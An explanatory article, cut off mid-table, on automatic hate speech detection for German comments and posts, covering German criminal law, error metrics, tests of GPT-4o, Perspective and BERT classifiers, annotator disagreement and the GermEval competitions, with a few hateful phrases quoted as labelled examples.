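# Automatic hate speech detection in German: missed hate, wrongful removal and the role of human moderators

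## How hate speech detection works and how its mistakes are counted

Automatic hate speech detection uses software to find posts that attack or demean people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, an ethnicity or a gender. Social media companies use it to screen posts, and some newspapers use it to screen the comments under their articles. They use it mainly because there are too many posts for human moderators to read. X, formerly Twitter, reports more than 500 million posts a day, according to *KI-basierte Erkennung beleidigender Äußerungen*, a dossier from the Austrian Lab for AI Trust (ALAIT), a research project that Austria's innovation ministry set up. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and, before it, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) have added legal pressure.

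The software can leave hate online, which is called under-blocking, or remove legitimate speech, which is called over-blocking. How often it makes each mistake depends on how good the model is, what the operator means by hate speech, how rare hate is among all posts, and how suspicious a post must look before the software acts.

### Hate speech, rude speech, rule-breaking and crime

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a protected group, as in "People of your religion are vermin". Rude or insulting speech that does not do this, such as "You are an idiot", is called offensive language. Hate can also be implicit, expressed without rude words through stereotype, irony or a coded term. Researchers differ on where offensive language ends and hate speech begins. *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues, 2025) cites a common definition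 of offensive language that includes any unacceptable language or targeted offence, veiled or direct, and so covers most hate speech as well. The "offensive" columns in two datasets may therefore cover rather different kinds of posts.

A platform's rules can cover more than hate speech. The Austrian newspaper Der Standard, whose forum Krejca and colleagues studied, also moderates for relevance, spam and personal data. It may delete an inoffensive comment about football under an article on pensions, for example. A model trained on such deletions learns the forum's rules, so its score doesn't measure how well it detects hate speech. ALAIT points out that most social media companies also write their own definitions of unacceptable speech.

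Hate speech is not itself an offence in the German Criminal Code, as Janssen and Hefendehl explain in their Freiburg University lecture notes, *Hate speech im Internet*. Prosecutors have to apply an existing provision to a post, and the two most important are section 130, incitement to hatred (*Volksverhetzung*), and section 185, insult.

Section 130 covers, among other things, inciting hatred or calling for violence against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group or another section of the population. It also covers attacking people's human dignity by insulting or maligning them for belonging to such a group. Its first paragraph requires that the statement be suited to disturbing the public peace. According to the Bundestag's research service, no disturbance has to follow, but the target must be part of the population living in Germany.

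That last condition can produce results that would surprise a layperson. Hoven and Witting, of Leipzig University, quote the reasoning in a case about a photograph of a refugee boat, apparently off Italy. The suspect had commented that the people should be shot and that there would then finally be quiet. The comment fell outside section 130 because it did not target part of the population in Germany. Almost any annotator would call it hate speech, and a classifier that flagged it as such would be correct, even though the comment was not an offence under section 130.

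Sections 185 to 187 protect a person's honour, whether or not the attack concerns the person's membership of a group. Section 185 punishes insult, typically a contemptuous opinion. Section 186 covers disparaging factual claims that nobody can prove true, and section 187 covers those the speaker knows to be false. An insult to a neighbour can therefore be a crime without being hate speech.

To turn these offences into labels for software, researchers have broken them into smaller questions. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, a paper for a German research competition, describe a scheme of six yes-or-no decisions that Frederike Zufall and two colleagues derived from the statute in 2019:

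1. Does the post target a living person, or a specific group distinguishable from the general public?
2. Is it disparaging?
3. Is it a factual claim or a value judgment? A factual claim ends the exercise, because a court would need evidence of its truth from outside the text.
4. If it is a value judgment, is it a taboo-breaking insult meant only to defame? Then it is punishable.
5. Does it contribute to a topic of public interest? Then it usually is not.
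6. Does it go beyond plausible criticism, mainly to offend? Then it usually is.

If the last three answers conflict, a judge has to weigh the circumstances, a step the scheme deliberately omits. Prosecutors usually pursue insult and defamation only if the victim asks them to, whereas they pursue offences under section 130 on their own initiative. Gnadt and colleagues concede that this limits the practical use of searching for insults automatically.

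The law is also changing, and a classifier trained on last year's labels does not reflect this year's amendments. In August 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, proposed a bill to make denying Israel's right to exist an offence under section 130, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesrat will Leugnung von Israels Existenzrecht bestrafen* (2026). Rath (2026), in *Strafrechtsverschärfung*, reported a government bill under which people sentenced to at least a year for incitement could lose the right to stand for election. Both were proposals at the time. In *Online content moderation* (2023), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had already asked lawmakers for a clearer threshold for illegal hate, so that moderators would not be in doubt about the rules.

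### From a post to a decision

Annotators or moderators first read thousands of posts and label each one, for example as hateful or not hateful. In the Der Standard data that Krejca and colleagues used, the main label was whether moderators had deleted the post. They had deleted 62,320 posts, and 1,011,773 were still online. These labels therefore include any mistakes the moderators made.

A developer can then train a model on the labelled posts, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the labels as often as possible, or write an instruction, called a prompt, for a language model that is already trained. Many systems give each new post a score, commonly between 0 and 1, with higher scores indicating hate more strongly. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the post is hateful. Developers who want to read scores as probabilities have to check separately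 whether they can.

The operator picks a threshold, and the program treats every post that scores above it as hateful. A program that sorts texts into categories is called a classifier. Some prompted models return no score. The basic prompt of Krejca and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that it was a forum moderator and asked for only a 0 (leave online) or a 1 (take offline). In such a system, the wording of the prompt and the rule for doubtful cases act as a threshold of sorts. Gnadt and colleagues counted undecided cases as not punishable, on the principle of "when in doubt, for the accused". They note that the opposite rule would be defensible if the aim were to find posts for a human to check.

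The last step is to act on the result, and removal is only one option. The newspaper might hold a flagged comment until a moderator has read it. A system is called human-in-the-loop if software flags or sorts posts and a person decides on them, and human-on-the-loop if the software decides and people check samples or complaints. According to ALAIT, most systems now in use have a medium to high degree of autonomy, and people look only at problem cases such as user complaints and unclear results. When a person makes the decision, a wrong flag takes up a moderator's time, but when the software decides, it can lead to the removal of a user's post.

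### Kinds of system

The simplest detector flags any post that contains a slur from a word list. It needs little computing power, and anyone can see why it flagged a post. However, it misses all hate that avoids the listed words, and it flags posts in which victims quote a slur to complain about it. Statistical classifiers such as logistic regression count the words in a post and learn from labelled examples how much weight to give each word.

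Fine-tuned language models take more of the sentence into account. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned general patterns of language from a large body of text and represents each word in relation to the words around it. A developer then fine-tunes it by training it further on labelled posts. Of the six major studies of German newspaper comments that Krejca and colleagues list, five used BERT, and the sixth, from 2017, predates it. Fine-tuning needs labelled posts of the right kind, and the finished model reproduces the judgement of the people who labelled them about what counts as hate speech.

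Customers of ready-made moderation services, such as Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and OpenAI's moderation service, don't have to train a model themselves. They send in a text and get back scores for fixed categories such as toxicity or harassment. A newspaper can choose its own threshold for these scores but cannot change how the vendor defines the categories. ALAIT objects that opaque private models end up setting the standard for what people may say. It also says that detection generally works better in English than in other languages because so much of the training material is in English.

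Large language models with written rules could solve this, since changing the policy only means editing the prompt, but they don't always follow the rules they are given. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) tested six language models on prosecutable hate speech and found that they often failed to use the legal information they received and relied on their original training instead. Gnadt and colleagues found that more concrete legal guidance helped on average for sections 185 to 187, using prompts that ranged from the bare section titles to the six decisions as separate questions. But they also cite earlier work on section 130 in which abstract prompts did better than detailed ones. It seems, then, that each model has to be tested to see whether it applies the rules in its prompt, and that requires a way to measure its performance.

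### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are hateful. That share is the prevalence. A classifier finds 90% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Both figures sound respectable. The standard way to lay out the result is a confusion matrix, which sets the true category of each post against the classifier's decision:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
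|---|---|---|
| Hateful (10,000) | 9,000 true positives (TP) | 1,000 false negatives (FN) |
| Not hateful (990,000) | 49,500 false positives (FP) | 940,500 true negatives (TN) |

If the software removes whatever it flags, the 1,000 false negatives are under-blocking and the 49,500 false positives are over-blocking. Two measures follow directly:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 9,000 / 58,500 = 15.4%

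Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 9,000 / 10,000 = 90%

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. This classifier misses one hateful post in ten (90% recall), but about 85% of its flags are wrong (about 15% precision).

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless here because a program that never flags anything would reach 99%, while the classifier reaches about 95%.

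Researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in a way that punishes a low value of either:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example F1 is 0.26 for the hateful class. One can work out the same score for the harmless class, where it comes to 0.97. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, however rare a class is:

Macro-F1 = (F1 of class 1 + … + F1 of class k) / k

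The macro-F1 here is (0.26 + 0.97) / 2, or about 0.62. The program that never flags anything gets roughly 0.50, so a macro-F1 of 0.6 or 0.7 is less impressive than it may sound.

Macro-F1 has a serious weakness for anyone deciding how to use a system: it does not distinguish between the two kinds of mistake. Gnadt and colleagues provide a very clean example. They gave one language model, Gemma-4 26B, the legal scheme and a few sample posts in its prompt, and they fine-tuned a smaller one, Gemma-4 E4B. The macro-F1 scores were 0.733 and 0.741, practically a tie. About 13% of the tweets in their data were criminally relevant, so per 1,000 tweets the reported precision and recall work out roughly like this:

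| | Prompted Gemma-4 26B | Fine-tuned Gemma-4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.445 | 0.702 |
| Recall | 0.740 | 0.431 |
| Relevant tweets found, of 130 | 96 | 56 |
| Relevant tweets missed | 34 | 74 |
| Harmless tweets flagged | 120 | 24 |

The prompted model flags five times as many harmless tweets as the other model but misses fewer than half as many relevant ones. Gnadt and colleagues consider it better for triage (sorting posts for human review), despite its slightly lower score.

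Scores in the same experiments also depended on the set-up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored a macro-F1 of 0.440 when its prompt held only the section titles, and 0.716 when it was given the six decisions and labelled examples. Because both were added at once, the decisions alone may not explain the improvement. A simple program that copied the label of whichever earlier tweet shared the most distinctive words scored 0.644, higher than most runs of the smaller language models, but it missed 64% of the relevant tweets.

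All these measures judge a classifier at one threshold. Average precision judges the whole ranking. Sort the posts from the highest score to the lowest, go down the list, and note the precision each time recall rises:

Average precision = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall after the first n posts. If a list contains two hateful posts, in first and fourth place, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is 0.75. Average precision approximates the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking scores about as high as the prevalence of hateful posts, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance where half the posts are hateful, but far better than chance where 1% are.

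Every one of these numbers takes the human labels as the truth, and humans disagree. Kappa is the usual measure of how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement is pₒ, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two people label 1,000 posts and each marks 100 as hateful, but only 50 posts are marked by both. They agree on 900 posts, or 90%. Chance alone would give 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators; Fleiss's version handles more. When kappa is low, some of a classifier's supposed errors are posts that a second annotator would have labeled the same way as the classifier.

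### Why rare hate makes most flags wrong

The 15% precision in the worked example comes from the 1% prevalence far more than from any defect in the classifier. With recall r, a false positive rate f (the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags) and prevalence p:

Precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

With r fixed at 90% and f at 5%, precision falls as hateful posts become rarer. It is 95% if half of the posts are hateful, about 53% if 5.8% are, which is the share of deleted posts in the Der Standard data, and 15% if 1% are.

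Test results can mislead readers because researchers often increase the share of the rare class in their data. Krejca and colleagues balanced theirs by randomly dropping comments that were still online until 62,320 remained, the same number as the deleted comments. This is sensible for training, since a model might otherwise learn to let everything through. But precision on a half-and-half test set is a poor guide to precision in a live forum, where most comments are fine.

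In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues tried to detect posts punishable under EU rules. Random guessing had a precision of 0.04, which means that only about 4% of the posts were punishable. Their fine-tuned model had a precision of 0.69 but a recall of 0.28, so it missed nearly three quarters of the punishable posts. Besides recognising hateful wording, the model had to determine whether a post attacked a group and whether EU law protected that group. In one error the researchers describe, it flagged a post that targeted no group.

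For at least half its flags to be right at 1% prevalence, a classifier with 90% recall could flag at most 0.9% of harmless posts. That is less than a fifth of the rate in the example.

### Moving the threshold

The operator can get there without a better model, at a price. Raising the threshold means that the software flags only the posts with the highest scores. Fewer harmless posts are among them, and so are fewer hateful ones. Lowering it does the reverse. The middle row below is the classifier from the worked example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same million posts:

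| Threshold | Recall | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 300 | 148,500 | 6% |
| Middle | 90% | 1,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| High | 60% | 4,000 | 4,950 | 55% |

Moving from the middle to the high threshold prevents 44,550 harmless posts from being flagged but leaves another 3,000 hateful ones online. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the missed posts are and what happens to the flagged ones. An operator who deletes flagged posts automatically has strong reason to choose the high threshold, though nearly half of the deletions in this example would still be mistakes. A newspaper whose moderators read every flagged comment might prefer the low threshold if it has enough staff to read 158,200 posts to find 9,700 hateful ones. To reduce both missed hate and wrongly flagged posts, an operator can't just change the threshold and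 needs a model that ranks the posts better, or more information about each post than its text.

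## Ready-made AI systems tested on German newspaper comments

In *Digital Guardians*, Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025) tested three ready-made systems on comments from German newspapers: OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) They used the versions available in mid-2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what a newspaper could buy today. The study is still worth examining because Weber and colleagues published full confusion matrices and rechecked some of their own labels, with awkward results.

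### The comments and the labelling rules

The comments come from HOCON34k, a collection of 34,223 reader comments from newspapers including the *tz* and the *Frankfurter Rundschau*. Several members of the team had helped build it. Twenty-nine people, including professional moderators, researchers and IT specialists, labelled the collection and marked 15.3% of the comments as hate speech.

The test used 1,592 comments, of which 329 (20.7%) were labelled hateful. All the comments came from a part of the collection that twelve annotators had labelled under the supervision of a lead moderator. The annotators' agreement was far above chance (Fleiss's kappa of 0.61), but they still disagreed on many comments.

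The annotators of HOCON34k followed rules derived from newspapers' codes of conduct. The rules cover racist, sexist, homophobic and antisemitic content, religious hatred, extremism, swear words, vulgar language, insults, threats and harassment. "Hate speech" in HOCON34k therefore includes a good deal of merely offensive language. For example, one comment labelled hateful reads "Wir werden nur verar", a cut-off way of saying "we're just being taken for fools". Below, "hateful" means hateful under these rules.

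GPT-4o received the rules in its prompt and had to answer yes or no for each comment. Weber and colleagues tried the prompt without examples, with one labelled example, and with four (two hateful and two not). The Moderation API uses OpenAI's own eleven categories, which include violence and self-harm, and the team counted a comment as flagged if any category applied. Perspective scores each comment from 0 to 1 in six categories, such as toxicity, insult and threat. The team counted a comment as flagged if its highest score passed the threshold, and tested thresholds of 0.38, 0.5 and 0.8.

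As a baseline they took a German BERT model that the makers of HOCON34k had fine-tuned on other comments from the same collection.

### What the systems found

Weber and colleagues ran each ready-made system three times. These are the results of the first run, with the baseline in the last row:

| | Hateful, flagged | Hateful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
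| GPT-4o, four examples | 229 | 100 | 221 | 1,042 |
| Moderation API | 231 | 98 | 384 | 879 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 6 | 323 | 1 | 1,262 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 280 | 49 | 577 | 686 |

Repeating the test made little difference. GPT-4o found 227 hateful comments in each of the other two runs, and Perspective gave identical results every time.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and Moderation API found nearly the same number of hateful comments, but the Moderation API wrongly flagged 163 more harmless ones. GPT-4o had an advantage because its prompt contained the newspapers' rules, while the Moderation API applied OpenAI's categories. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven systems, including GPT-4o and Perspective, and found that some flagged content that others accepted. They didn't test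 German content, but a German newspaper choosing a vendor faces the same inconsistency.

Perspective's very poor result is largely due to the threshold. The service's guidance recommended thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 for research, but hardly any of these comments reached 0.8. With a threshold of 0.38, Perspective found 154 hateful comments and wrongly flagged 187 harmless ones. This was a clear improvement, but its precision (45%) and recall (47%) were still below those of GPT-4o with four examples (51% and 69%, averaged over the runs).

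Perspective returned error messages for some dialect comments, links and unintelligible strings when the team did not specify that the text was German. Each error counted as "not hateful". Setting the language to German removed the errors.

Accuracy, the share of comments classified correctly, would have hidden nearly all of these results. GPT-4o with four examples scored 79.9%, compared with 79.3% for a program that never flags anything. The BERT model, which found the most hate, scored only 60.7%.

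### If the software deleted comments by itself

Suppose the newspaper let each system delete whatever it flagged. The same confusion matrices then give the following:

| | Comments deleted | Harmless share of deletions | Hateful share of what stays online |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, four examples | 450 | 49% | 8.8% |
| Moderation API | 615 | 62% | 10.0% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 7 | 14% | 20.4% |
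| Fine-tuned BERT | 857 | 67% | 6.7% |

Perspective would barely change the forum, lowering the share of hateful comments from 20.7% to 20.4%. The BERT model would leave the smallest share of hateful comments, but it would delete more than half of all comments, and two out of three deletions would be mistakes. A newspaper that moderated this way would probably soon lose its commenters.

GPT-4o comes closest to being usable, but it would delete almost one harmless comment for every hateful one it removed and leave 100 of the 329 hateful comments online. The share of wrong deletions would be even higher in a forum where fewer than one in five comments are hateful.

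The BERT model did poorly in this table partly because of the threshold its developers chose. They picked 0.523 because it did best on a measure that rewards recall, and a higher threshold would have left many of the 577 harmless comments unflagged. GPT-4o had no adjustable threshold in this experiment because it answered only yes or no.

### Why the moderators accepted so many false alarms

Weber and colleagues report that the newspaper moderators who helped label HOCON34k mainly wanted as little undetected hate as possible and could tolerate more false alarms in return. The moderators did not want software that deletes comments. People reviewed every comment anyway, so a false alarm took only a moment to check and did not affect readers. Missed hate was more serious, because a moderator who trusts the software may look less carefully at comments it has passed.

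The study therefore relies on the F2 score, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

A missed hateful comment (FN) weighs four times as much in the denominator as a false alarm (FP). The formula printed in the paper has a 9 where the 5 belongs, but the published scores match the correct version. For GPT-4o in the table above:

F2 = (5 × 229) / (5 × 229 + 4 × 100 + 221) = 0.65

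The BERT model scores 0.64, so the two are level on this measure, although one makes more than twice as many false alarms as the other. The Moderation API reaches 0.60, barely better than the 0.57 that a program would score by flagging every comment.

Weber and colleagues averaged F2 with a rescaled Matthews correlation coefficient so that a system could not get the top score by flagging nearly everything. The coefficient measures how closely a system's decisions match the labels across all four cells of the confusion matrix. GPT-4o did best with one example in the prompt, scoring 0.706 against 0.652 for the BERT model, which is the lead of about five percentage points that the paper reports. GPT-4o did slightly worse with four examples than with one, which surprised the team.

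If moderators read every comment, the software saves them no reading and can only point them to comments that need a second look. It saves work once they stop reading the comments it hasn't flagged, but then the 49 hateful comments missed by the BERT model, or the 100 missed by GPT-4o, stay up. Compared with GPT-4o, the BERT model would give moderators 407 more comments to read and lead them to 51 more hateful ones, or about eight extra comments for each extra find. That does not seem excessive when the alternative is to read everything.

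### Rechecking the labels

While reviewing the errors, Weber and colleagues noticed labels that broke their own rules. One comment called on others to catch "das schwein" (the pig) and do as the people in Bolivia had done. It was labelled as not hate speech.

The team first had four experienced annotators relabel a sample of 91 comments. Each annotator disagreed with the existing label on between 16 and 26 comments. All four agreed with one another on only 51, and on five of those they agreed that the existing label was wrong. The team estimated from this that between 78 and 96 of the 1,592 test labels might be wrong.

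The four annotators also marked comments that lacked enough context to judge. Two of them marked about a fifth of the 91 comments (18 and 21), and the other two marked about half (42 and 45). A classifier that is given only the comment still has to classify all of them.

Relabelling the whole test set would have taken too long, so the team used GPT-4o to choose which labels to check. They ran it three times without giving it examples, and its majority answer differed from the existing label on 314 comments. They excluded one because an annotation was missing, and three annotators relabelled the other 313 without seeing the earlier verdicts. The annotators changed 201 labels, 137 from harmless to hateful and 64 the other way. All three agreed on only 155 of the 313 comments.

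The team then repeated the experiments with the new labels, under which 401 comments were hateful:

| | Recall, old labels | Recall, new labels | Precision, old labels | Precision, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 68% | 75% | 52% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, one example | 77% | 95% | 47% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 69% | 93% | 51% | 58% |
| Moderation API | 70% | 77% | 38% | 49% |
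| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 2% | 1% | 86% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 85% | 86% | 33% | 45% |

With examples in its prompt, GPT-4o now missed very little. It still could not safely delete comments by itself, since more than four in ten of its flags were wrong.

The procedure favoured GPT-4o, as Weber and colleagues acknowledge. If GPT-4o and the original annotator had both called a harmless comment hateful, nobody rechecked it, and the shared mistake still counted as a correct answer for GPT-4o. Where the two disagreed, rechecking could only raise GPT-4o's score, because a changed label turned one of its errors into a correct answer and an unchanged label made no difference. For the other systems, a changed label could just as well turn a correct answer into an error.

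In the sample of 91 comments, GPT-4o had agreed with the annotators on all 51 on which they were unanimous, including the five with wrong labels. This suggests that it flagged most of the clear-cut mistakes. But 51 comments is a small number, and the team ran this check with the four-example prompt, not the one it later used to find the disputed labels. The team could have settled the question by rechecking a random selection of the labels that GPT-4o agreed with.

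GPT-4o with four examples flagged 450 comments in its first run on the old labels and 655 in its first run on the new ones, although the two sets of comments were identical except for one comment dropped from the second. Within each round, its repeated runs differed by fewer than 20 flags. New labels can't change a model's answers, only which of them count as right, so something else must have changed between the two rounds. Weber and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

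GPT-4o's recall rose from 69% to 93% with the new labels, but this increase is a poor measure of how much the bad labels had understated its recall, because the model also flagged about 200 more comments than before. If it had repeated its earlier answers, the new labels could have raised its recall to about 91% at most, and its precision would then have risen to about 81%. Because of the extra flagged comments, its precision stayed near 58%.

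### What faulty labels do to a score

If the new labels are taken as correct, the original annotators can be scored as if they were a classifier. Of the 401 comments that are hateful under the new labels, they had marked 264 as hateful, a recall of 66%. Their precision was 80%, and their F1 score was 0.72.

A detector that reproduced the new labels exactly would have scored an F1 of only 0.72 on the original test. GPT-4o's 0.59 looks rather better compared with 0.72 than with a perfect 1. The new labels are not fully reliable either, because of the way the team selected them and how often the annotators split two to one.

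Small differences between systems on such a test therefore mean very little. The team changed about 13% of the labels, while GPT-4o's headline lead over the BERT model was five points. A newspaper would learn more from having two or three of its moderators independently label a few hundred of its own comments before it looked at any vendor's score. If the moderators can't agree on a comment, it makes no sense to count the software's label as an error.

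### What has happened to Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, handled requests for access only until February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. As of early December 2026, existing customers can still use Perspective.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They criticise Jigsaw for retraining the model without numbering the versions or publishing a list of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number counted as toxic fell by 49%. Perspective's 6 hits out of 329 date from June 2024. The same test might have given a different result a year later, but nobody will be able to check this after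 the shutdown.

Hartmann and colleagues also explain why Perspective's scores were so hard to use. Jigsaw had scaled them to a collection in which half of the texts were toxic, unlike in any real forum. The system also read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation, so abuse later in a long comment did not affect the score. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets, which preserves old results but does not help with new comments.

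### Newer tests on German comments

GPT-4o is two and a half years old, and later studies have tested other models. Their results mostly confirm that the set-up matters as much as the model.

*Improving hate speech detection with large language models* (Umansky, Kubli and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on prompts. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o released in July 2024, instructions in German and 494 comments posted under online articles, 238 of which were hateful or toxic. With the same instructions that human annotators had received, the model flagged 226 of the 238 and wrongly flagged 106 others. After the researchers added a short United Nations definition of hate speech to the prompt, it flagged 180 of the 238 and wrongly flagged 62 others.

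A third prompt asked the model to choose between "hate speech", "toxic speech" and "neither". The model flagged 230 of the 238 comments it should have flagged, along with 144 harmless ones. Umansky and colleagues list only 94 hits because they leave out the 136 comments that the model correctly flagged but labelled "toxic speech".

They also fine-tuned the model on small sets of labelled comments, and the results depended on who had labelled them. After training on 250 comments labelled by research assistants, it found 199 of the 238 and wrongly flagged 40. With labels from an NGO, it found 133 and wrongly flagged 18.

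The version trained by the research assistants has a precision of 83% on a test set in which nearly half the comments were hateful. GPT-4o initially had a precision of 51% on HOCON34k, where hateful comments are less common. That difference explains most of the gap. At HOCON34k's share of hateful comments, the first model would have a precision of about 58%.

Fine-tuning also improved smaller models that anyone can download. Leitner and Rehm (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of LLMs for German Text Classification*, tested Llama 3.2, EuroLLM and Teuken on toxic German comments from social media. The models reached macro-F1 scores of 0.37 to 0.60 with prompts alone and 0.68 to 0.70 after fine-tuning. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (2025) likewise found that prompted models scored lower than fine-tuned ones on most real-world test sets across eight non-English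 languages.

HOCON34k's annotators often wanted more context, so an obvious remedy is to give the software more than the comment itself. Krejca and colleagues tried this on their balanced set of Der Standard comments, where guessing would have been right half the time. An older type of neural network, trained on the newspaper's own data, classified about 66% of comments correctly from the text alone, 70% when also given the article's title and topic, and 73% when given all of that plus the number of the user's earlier comments still online.

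That last piece of information is a little troubling, because two readers could write the same sentence and be treated differently. Krejca and colleagues name fairness as a concern for future work.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model when the study was published, did not perform better when given context. Its accuracy ranged from 61% to 64% across seven prompts, below the 68% of a simple word-counting program. When the prompt included the article's title, a summary of the forum's rules and a request to explain the decision, the model caught more of the deleted comments but also flagged more of those that had not been deleted.

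Somewhat newer models made better use of context in *HICC* (Schmid, von Däniken and colleagues, 2025). The test used German posts from X that trained student workers had picked out as hateful or toxic. GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku recognised 88% to 89% of these posts in isolation and 90% to 93% when given the earlier posts in the conversation. On the 102 posts that ordinary moderation tools rated as least suspicious, the gain was 15 to 19 percentage points. These figures measure only recall, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The student workers had not systematically labelled harmless posts, so the test cannot show how many more false alarms the extra context caused.

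The most recent test on newspaper comments supports the same conclusion. netidee's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), a project report from August, describes a master's thesis that tested several large language models on more than 11,000 German-language comments labelled by professional moderators. Larger models benefited fairly consistently from context such as the article's title or the preceding comments, while smaller ones sometimes became less accurate when they received too much. Showing the models similar comments that moderators had already judged helped with only some tasks. The report doesn't name the models or give scores, which makes it impossible to compare its results with those for GPT-4o.

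It is therefore unclear how a current model would handle the 1,592 comments from HOCON34k. It would probably do better than GPT-4o did in 2024, though the labels would limit how much of the improvement could be measured. The more detailed results for recent models come from short social media posts. The Munich competition team tried GPT-5.5 on tweets, and *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) covers GPT-5.1 and Perspective in its audit of a day on Twitter.

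## The German research competitions of 2025 and 2026

GermEval is a series of competitions, called shared tasks, in which researchers test software on German text. In each task, the organisers release labelted texts that teams use to build a system. The teams then run their systems on other texts, and the organisers score all the answers in the same way against labels they have kept secret. This makes the systems much easier to compare than if each team had chosen its own test.

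The contests of 2018 and 2019 dealt with offensive language in tweets, and one in 2021 with toxic comments. A new contest in 2025 covered what its organisers call harmful content: calls to action, attacks on Germany's democratic order and approval of violence. They repeated it in 2026 and added criminal defamation.

None of these categories is the same as hate speech. For example, a call to join a demonstration counts as a call to action even if the demonstration is peaceful. Conversely, when the organisers looked for more violent comments to add to the 2025 data, they rejected 26 that were highly racist but did not refer directly to violence. The contests instead test whether software can draw fine distinctions between German posts that sound alike.

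### The 2025 competition

Felser, Spranger and Siegel (2025), in *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection*, describe the data and results. Most of the tweets come from the Twitter network of a group considered right-wing extremist and date from December 2014 to July 2016. This collection has 11,551 tweets, made up of 54 posts and comments on them. There were three tasks:

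- Calls to action: does the tweet ask its readers to do something, whether legal or not? "AWO abschaffen" (abolish AWO, a German welfare organisation) counts as a call.
- The democratic basic order: is the tweet subversive (it wants to overthrow the government by force), agitation (for example, propaganda for a banned organisation), lawful criticism, or none of these?
- Violence: does the tweet trivialise, support, glorify, incite or announce violence?

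Four people from a pool of 88 students and research assistants in digital forensics labelled each tweet. They often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa was 0.39 for calls to action, 0.42 for the democratic order and 0.38 for violence, compared with 0.61 for the newspaper comments that Weber and colleagues used. Felser and colleagues calculated the values for the tweets after discarding those without a majority label, so agreement on the full collection was presumably lower.

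Eleven teams took part. The best macro-F1 scores were 87% for calls to action, 71% for the democratic order and 87% for violence. A team from Würzburg won the calls to action and violence tasks without tailoring its methods much. It applied simple methods to 38 language models, according to the University of Würzburg's *GermEval@Konvens' 25 Participation* (2025).

The winning system for detecting violence scored 87%, but it missed 70 of 241 violent tweets and wrongly flagged 42 others. The score is the average of two F1 scores, about 75% for violent tweets and 98% for harmless ones. The winning system for calls to action missed 66 of 289 calls and wrongly flagged 71 other tweets. Felser and colleagues give precision and recall only as averages over the harmful and harmless classes, so these counts were calculated from those averages and the number of tweets in each class.

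### Four tasks in 2026

The 2026 contest kept the three themes and added defamatory offences under sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code, according to *GermEval Shared Task, Workshops, and Tutorials*, the call for participation from the host conference, KONVENS. For the new task, the organisers used tweets labelled with the six-question legal scheme that Gnadt and colleagues used in their prompts.

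In this task, the label given to an insult depends heavily on its target. Among the labelled examples that Gnadt and colleagues reproduce, a tweet calling a named person a "roter vollpfosten" (red idiot) counts as criminally relevant, but "Krankes Pack!" (sick rabble) does not. A tweet saying that some "Drecksgelumpe" (filthy rabble) should be glad to be allowed here at all doesn't count either. That tweet is apparently about migrants and would be hate speech under most definitions, but a system that flagged it as criminally relevant would lose points.

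A team from Nuremberg, Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, won all four tasks. These are the best scores from both years, with the rarest class in the 2026 training data:

| Task | Best macro-F1, 2025 | Best macro-F1, 2026 | Rarest class in 2026 training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 86.98 | 89.56 | 1,434 calls among 15,839 tweets |
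| Democratic order | 71.22 | 71.63 | 53 subversive tweets among 15,853 |
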